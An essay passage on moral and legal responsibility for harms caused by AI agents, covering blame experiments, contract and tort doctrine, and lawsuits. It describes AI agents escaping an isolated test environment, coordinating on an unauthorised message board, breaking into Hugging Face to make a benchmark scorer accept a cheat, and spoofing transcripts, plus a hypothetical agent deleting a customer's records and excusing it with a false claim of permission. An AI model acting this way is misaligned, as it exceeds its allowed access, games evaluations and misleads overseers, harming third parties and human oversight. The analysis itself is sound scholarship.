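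Companies might fill what is left of the gap. List notes that economists routinely explain firms as agents that choose between options, and that the philosopher Kendy Hess thinks such collectives act freely and are morally responsible. A company can have a policy that no single employee chose, and can be at fault for it even when every employee behaved reasonably. Holding the company responsible helps with harms that come from poor organisation, but not with the hospital case, where the organisation worked as it should.

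In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, and it does not need free will or mental states. They thought a program could be accountable for a harm without being responsible for it, just as we can credit a rescue dog with saving someone without holding it responsible. The fitting response is to modify, disconnect or delete the program.

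This lets us assess a machine's conduct even when no person did wrong. But the word "moral" may add little. We would repair a dangerous machine whether or not it was a moral agent, and a fixed program that broke fingers would need repair as urgently as one that could change its own rules. Calling the repair a form of accountability may also make it seem that someone has already answered for the harm.

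### How people blame machines

Experiments suggest that many people do not baulk at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible, although Sparrow expected them to. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart gave 347 people a story about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis is aware of a 20 percent chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. Each participant read about one of three versions of Jarvis. The simplest had concepts such as potato and dollar, but not pollution or human health. The second also had the concepts of pollution and human health, could talk, and formed hypotheses about what people think and feel. The third had all of this and something like emotions.

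People judged the simplest robot much less reckless and less blameworthy than the other two, though they thought its action just as wrong. Adding emotions made no difference. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a machine once it can represent other minds. But the second robot differed from the first in several ways at once, and its understanding of what pollution does to people may have mattered as much. They also conclude that people transfer blame from the company to a sophisticated robot. The evidence for that is weak, since people blamed the company only slightly less and the difference just missed the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

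In their other experiment, Stuart and Kneer told 513 people a similar story in which Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew or did not know that the fertiliser pollutes groundwater. Participants judged the action equally wrong in all three cases, and blame depended mostly on whether Jarvis knew. They could also say that the robot merely "knew", in quotation marks, or that it had information, but they tended not to choose these weaker descriptions. The robot received somewhat less blame than the human or the company, and it received less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm occurs, people are wary of excusing the humans responsible. They did not test this explanation, and the difference between these outcomes was barely significant when the robot knew and not significant when it didn't.

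In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used stories in which somebody hacks bank accounts for money, and varied where the goal came from. About 50 to 85 people in each group rated the blame from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person chose the goal and the hacking, and the AI carried it out | 47 | 87 |
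| The person asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both, in order to gain influence | 73 | 49 |
| The AI asked for money, and the person chose hacking | 26 | 94 |

Participants blamed an AI almost equally whether it pursued its own goal or its user's. They blamed it more when it had chosen the criminal means. So these participants, at least, did not treat being given a goal by someone else as an excuse. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that participants were not told how the AI got its values, and that a goal from a user is not the same as a value from a designer.

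The ratings also changed for reasons that seem irrelevant. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model directing a separate tool, the user who had merely asked for money received 28 points of blame instead of 50, although the user had done the same thing. Adding a careless developer to the story lowered the user's ratings and left the AI's largely unchanged. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, by contrast, participants never blamed an owned agent more than they blamed its owner. People may expect control from an owner but not from someone who types a request.

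Lazarev's phrase "the robot broke the child's finger" makes the robot the grammatical agent, which may also affect how people assign responsibility. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous advice put people in hospital. In one version the program "made an error", and in the other it generated a recommendation. Students rated responsibility on a scale up to 100, giving the company an average of about 70, the AI 49 and the patients 43. The AI's average was nearly identical in the two versions, but in a statistical model that took experience into account, the active wording raised the AI's responsibility among students who knew little about AI. Students also disagreed sharply about the AI, with 16 giving it no responsibility and 11 giving it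 the full 100.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI a share at least once. The experimenters then told the jurors that an AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. In 73 percent of the cases in which the AI had received a share, some of that share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Much of this was arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, blame still shifted toward the victim or the user in 27 percent of cases. In the Moscow robot arm case, officials also found fault with the boy.

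None of this settles whether blaming a machine is ever justified, but it is relevant evidence for followers of Strawson, who understand responsibility through what people resent and excuse. The ratings vary with knowledge and choice, as Strawsonians would expect. However, people also excuse a user because a story gives the AI two parts, so their practice is not yet a good guide to what anyone deserves.

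### A bad move, a broken finger and a deleted file

We can criticise a chess engine's bad move without blaming the engine. Keshet calls this kind of criticism thin normativity, which applies to anything we can measure against a standard. If the engine found the move by searching, the mistake is the engine's, in the sense that its own evaluation led to it. If the move came from an opening book, as Deep Blue's knight sacrifice probably did, any mistake belongs to whoever compiled the book. In either case, the bad move itself wrongs nobody.

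If anyone was at fault for the injury in Moscow, the boy was wronged, but it is difficult to attribute that wrong to the robot. Crushing his finger did not serve the end of winning, as taking a piece did. PC Gamer suggests that the robot either had not finished moving or misread the situation. If nothing in the robot represented fingers, the injury is not evidence of what ends it was pursuing.

A better robot might have a camera that recognises hands. It might estimate a 20 percent chance of catching a child's finger, weigh this against the seconds left on its clock, and reach for the piece. If it then injured the child, we could attribute the injury to the robot as a risk it took in order to win, and Kneer and Stuart's participants might well call it reckless. But we still couldn't ask the robot why it took the risk. We would have to ask the people who decided how it should weigh an injury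 against lost time.

Suppose Birch, a language-model agent, deletes a customer's only copy of some records to finish a task sooner, and afterwards says, "I thought that I had permission." Birch is answerable only if this reply depends on what led to the deletion. To test this, its operators could rerun the task and tell Birch explicitly that it has no permission to delete the records. If it deletes them anyway, the belief it reported was probably not its reason. If it stops and asks, the reply is more credible. But one change of wording can alter a model's behaviour in several ways, so the operators would need to try other wordings.

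To deserve blame, Birch would also have to understand why losing the records matters to the customer, and that understanding would have to be able to stop Birch from losing them. Language models can explain at length why such a loss is serious. The operators could test whether its seriousness affects what Birch does by varying how much the customer stands to lose and seeing whether Birch takes more care when the loss would be greater.

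Even if it does, it is unclear what we would be blaming. The run that deleted the records may end before anyone complains, and the next run may have no memory of it. The developers could train the underlying model to be more careful, but that would change thousands of runs that had deleted nothing. Miranda Fricker holds that the main aim of blaming someone to their face is to make them feel sorry for what they did, and none of these tests shows whether Birch can feel sorry. If Fricker is right, an agent like Birch might be answerable for a deletion in a limited way without being liable to blame for it.

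Whatever responsibility Birch has does not reduce that of the people around it. Two people who plan a burglary together can each be fully to blame, although experimenters who ask for percentages force their participants to divide the fault. As Nguyen and colleagues mention, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Their developers would be just as responsible even if those agents could explain exactly why they did it.

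## How the law treats acts of systems whose intentions are in doubt

A court may have to decide who is liable for a break-in by AI agents even if nobody can say for certain what the agents intended. Judges often infer intentions from conduct, and some legal rules don't require intention at all.

### What intent does in law

Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) distinguishes three functions of intent in law, one of which is to give effect to agreements. In 1952, over drinks, a Virginia farmer named Zehmer signed an agreement on the back of a restaurant bill to sell his farm to a man named Lucy for $50,000. Zehmer later said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because Lucy had reasonably believed he was serious. American statutes also recognise contracts that computer programs make without human review. In those cases, the intent comes from the decision to use the program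 to make contracts.

The law also uses intent to grade culpability. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, ranks four states of mind. Suppose a builder drops a brick from a roof and kills a woman below. He acted with purpose if he was aiming at her, and with knowledge if he was practically certain the brick would hit her. He was reckless if he realised someone might well be there and dropped it anyway, and negligent if he should have realised this but didn't. Juries usually have to infer the defendant's state of mind from the circumstances. When the defendant is a company, courts treat an employee's state of mind as the company's, and sometimes add together what several employees knew.

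The law's third use of intent is to identify conduct that creates a foreseeable risk. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he could be liable without having wanted to hurt her if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

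The law can hold a person responsible for a harm that was not their end. In Anscombe's example, a man pumps poisoned water to a house to earn his wages, not to kill the people who live there. Under the Model Penal Code he is still guilty of murder, because he knows that the water will kill them.

### Looking to the programmer

When a program's own intentions are in doubt, a court can ask what the people behind it knew. The leading example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a software error left Quoine's platform without outside market prices. B2C2's program could not find enough other orders to calculate a price, so it offered ether at a price its programmer had set in advance, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's platform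 was automatically buying ether to close out two customers' positions, and it paid that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which, as *Algorithmic contracts* explains, applies when one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knows it. In an earlier Singapore case, a website offered laser printers for S$66 instead of S$3,854. Buyers who knew the price had to be an error ordered more than 1,600 printers, and the courts refused to enforce the sales. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the ether trades until they were over.

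The trial judge compared the programs to a kitchen blender, because they did only what their programmers had set them to do and did not know why. The Court of Appeal agreed, four to one, that Quoine was liable for breach of contract and that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* sets out the test, under which Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or had reason to know, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and that he acted to take advantage of this. The court considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the price as a fallback, not to exploit a mistake, so the trades stood.

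In dissent, Jonathan Mance asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Anyone who saw a price 250 times too high would have known something had gone wrong. On his approach, B2C2 was not entitled to keep a windfall merely because it had left the trading to a machine.

Both courts emphasised that the programs were deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind counts when a system is not deterministic and no person is involved at the time of the contract. I doubt that determinism is the right test. Turning off random sampling makes a language model nearly deterministic, but its developers still can't work out in advance everything it will do. The knowledge of B2C2's programmer was a good guide to his program because he had chosen the fallback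 price himself. In a trained system, the step that causes the problem may not have been chosen by anyone.

### Judging conduct without intent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose relying on objective standards. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many legal rules impose liability only on someone with a certain intention or state of mind.
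2. AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do.
3. If those rules stay as they are, people could escape liability by having a program do what a person would otherwise have done.
4. The law should therefore hold AI programs to objective standards of behaviour, which means holding the people and companies that design, deploy and use them to such standards.

Courts applied objective standards long before computers existed. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, and should not suffer for being less intelligent than others. The court held that he had to take the care a prudent man would have taken. Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume that an actor intends the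 foreseeable consequences of what it does, or impose strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault.

Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation. An American public official who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot invents a bribery conviction for a mayor, the mayor may be unable to prove either. Ayres and Balkin point out that the rule exists so that fear of lawsuits doesn't stop people from discussing public affairs, and that a program has no such fear. They would treat the false statement more like an injury from a badly designed product, and ask whether the companies involved had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

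The second premise is open to dispute, but the proposal doesn't really depend on it. The farmer had intentions, but the court did not need to examine them. A more serious difficulty is that reasonable care may depend on what a system is trying to achieve. Suppose one sales agent gives customers false information because it misread a price list, and another does so because false information increases sales. Correcting the list solves the first company's problem. If the second company blocks one lie, its agent may find another. A court that ignored this difference would misjudge what precautions each company should have taken.

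### Attributing intention for a particular purpose

Gervais and Nay don't think that courts have to decide whether AI systems really have intentions. They propose that courts treat a system's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes and not for others, while people remain liable for it. Their test amounts to four steps:

1. Separate three questions that people often run together: whether the system is a legal person, whether the law may attribute intent to its conduct, and how the law should manage the risk and compensate victims. A court can answer the second without saying yes to the first.
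2. Identify the legal rule in question and the job that intent does in it. The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.
3. Weigh five factors: how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it persists toward a goal despite obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is.
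4. Divide the responsibility among the developers, the businesses that deploy the system or build it into their products, and the users, according to what each of them controlled.

They ran two experiments to support the first two factors. In one, an agent had to set up a small web server while the experimenters created problems such as missing software and faulty permissions. In 50 trials it often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

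Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the experiments don't establish what the agents wanted, and a chess engine persists toward checkmate at least as reliably. The experiments are more useful as evidence of what people knew. A company that knows its agents keep looking for ways around obstacles can't easily claim it had no idea they might do the same in a bank or a hospital. Gervais and Nay therefore think that releasing such a system without adequate safeguards could be reckless, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. They also suggest that deliberately avoiding tests could count as wilful blindness, which courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. They reject criminal guilt for the system itself, because punishment requires someone it makes sense to blame.

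Gervais and Nay's main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A fourteen-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after becoming intensely attached to a chatbot. According to his mother's complaint, the chatbot did not direct him to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool and that its output was protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. Gervais and Nay read the decision as based on how the company had designed the chatbot and whether it could have foreseen that users would become dependent on it, not on whether the chatbot was conscious. They compare it to *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a ten-year-old girl died after attempting a dangerous challenge that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expressive act, not the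 algorithm's.

Gervais and Nay admit that these courts did not adopt their framework. The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. The case also does little to distinguish their proposal from the alternatives, because nobody claimed that the chatbot intended the boy's death. The claim was that the company had built something to keep users talking and had failed to protect vulnerable users. A court can assess that by looking at the company's choices or by applying an ordinary standard of care. Attributing intention to the system would matter more if the system pursued something its designers had not chosen.

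Also, only some of the five factors are evidence that a system is pursuing an end. Initiative and persistence are, but opacity and a risky setting are not, since a faulty thermometer in a hospital may have both. Those two are reasons to make it easier for victims to recover damages, which belongs under Gervais and Nay's third question. And the factors have no assigned weights, so two judges could agree on all five and still disagree about whether the conduct was intentional.

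### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models, including unreleased ones, in an environment that should have been isolated. Agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

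OpenAI said the agents had acted on their own to steal solutions for a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a somewhat different conclusion after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the benchmark, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it.

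According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and METR reconstructed their motive as wanting to understand how the scoring program worked. The agents had a way to cheat and seem to have been trying mainly to find out whether it would count, rather than looking for answers. By Ward and colleagues' definition, they intended to learn about the scoring if they would have left Hugging Face alone had they already known how the scoring worked. However, the investigators had to rely largely on transcripts, and 7 percent of those they examined were spoofed.

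OpenAI presumably wanted the agents to show how well they could hack the benchmark's targets. Nobody meant to give them the different end of getting the scoring program to accept a cheat, and in pursuing it they resemble the man in the chess room who finds a red pen and draws his own stars.

Several lawsuits followed. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over this and other incidents, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Four days later, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models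 it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. A company spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

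### An end that nobody meant to confer

If a court looks only to the people behind the agents, as in *Quoine*, the agents' end has no legal weight of its own, and the case depends on who at OpenAI knew what, and when. This is a problem for LASST, which alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January, which prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". But ruling out that defence doesn't show that anybody at OpenAI knew about the break-in.

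Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. California alleges more cautiously that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Legally, someone who ignored a sign knew about it and may have been reckless, while someone who missed it was at most negligent. If nobody noticed the signs, a court that asked only about actual knowledge would be left with a responsibility gap.

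An objective standard avoids this problem, and much of California's case depends on one. The state can argue that a careful company would have contained and watched the agents better, whatever they were after. The dispute is then about what OpenAI could have foreseen. Hardly anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board to study a scoring program. But courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and it was well known by 2026 that models sometimes cheat on tests. California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those cases would show what the company could have foreseen only if it learned of enough of them before July.

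OpenAI's reply about the other labs could help either side. If every lab had identified the problem, it is harder to call the attack unforeseeable. But a company that took the same precautions as its competitors has some evidence, though not conclusive, that it acted reasonably. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most other owners didn't provide radios either.

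The factors that Gervais and Nay propose mostly favour treating the break-in as intentional.

| Factor | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Initiative | High, since nobody told them to communicate or to attack Hugging Face |
| Persistence | High, since they worked on the scoring problem for days |
| Reliance | None, since Hugging Face was not dealing with them |
| Opacity | Mixed, since they left many messages but some transcripts were spoofed |
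| Setting | High risk, since OpenAI was testing their ability to hack |

If the law treated the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's, as it treats an employee's knowledge as a company's, LASST might be able to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly even if no employee knew. There is some evidence that the agents could tell what they were doing. A passage quoted under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that decided not to participate because it judged the activity malicious. But one agent's judgment doesn't establish what the other 700 knew. Gervais and Nay are also most reluctant to attribute intent under criminal law, and the computer crime law is part of California's Penal Code, though LASST's suit is civil.

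The agents' end also matters a great deal if we compare them to employees. Employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of assigned work, but not for an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An engineer who breaks into a supplier's office to finish a project on time is still, in a sense, working for the company. It is less clear whether that is true of an engineer who breaks in to learn how to fake the company's own safety tests. If METR is right about the motive, the Hugging Face agents were more like the second engineer, because a benchmark that accepts cheats is useless to OpenAI.

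I don't think this should excuse OpenAI. An employee who cheats on a test has a life and interests outside the company, so we can say she was acting for herself. The agents' interest in the score came from OpenAI's training and the task OpenAI set them. The law on animals is a better comparison. The keeper of a dog that is known to bite is liable for its bites, even if they serve no purpose of the keeper's. Gervais and Nay mention this rule and add that animals, unlike AI systems, are not engineered. That difference is a reason to expect more of a developer than of a dog's owner.

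Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that holding people liable will be enough. They argue that an AI system's goals emerge from training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls, so the law will sometimes have to influence the system directly. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run, which could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Paying damages for harm would leave it with less money and computing power for whatever its AI managers were trying to achieve, so they would have a reason to avoid causing harm even if they did not care about the law. Gervais and Nay object that legal personhood of any kind could shift blame away from the people who still have control.

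That objection is convincing for the Hugging Face case. The agents owned nothing a court could take, and OpenAI decided what they worked on, how it scored them and how closely it watched them. The A-corp makes more sense for an agent that runs for years on money it has earned and whose owners rarely check on it.
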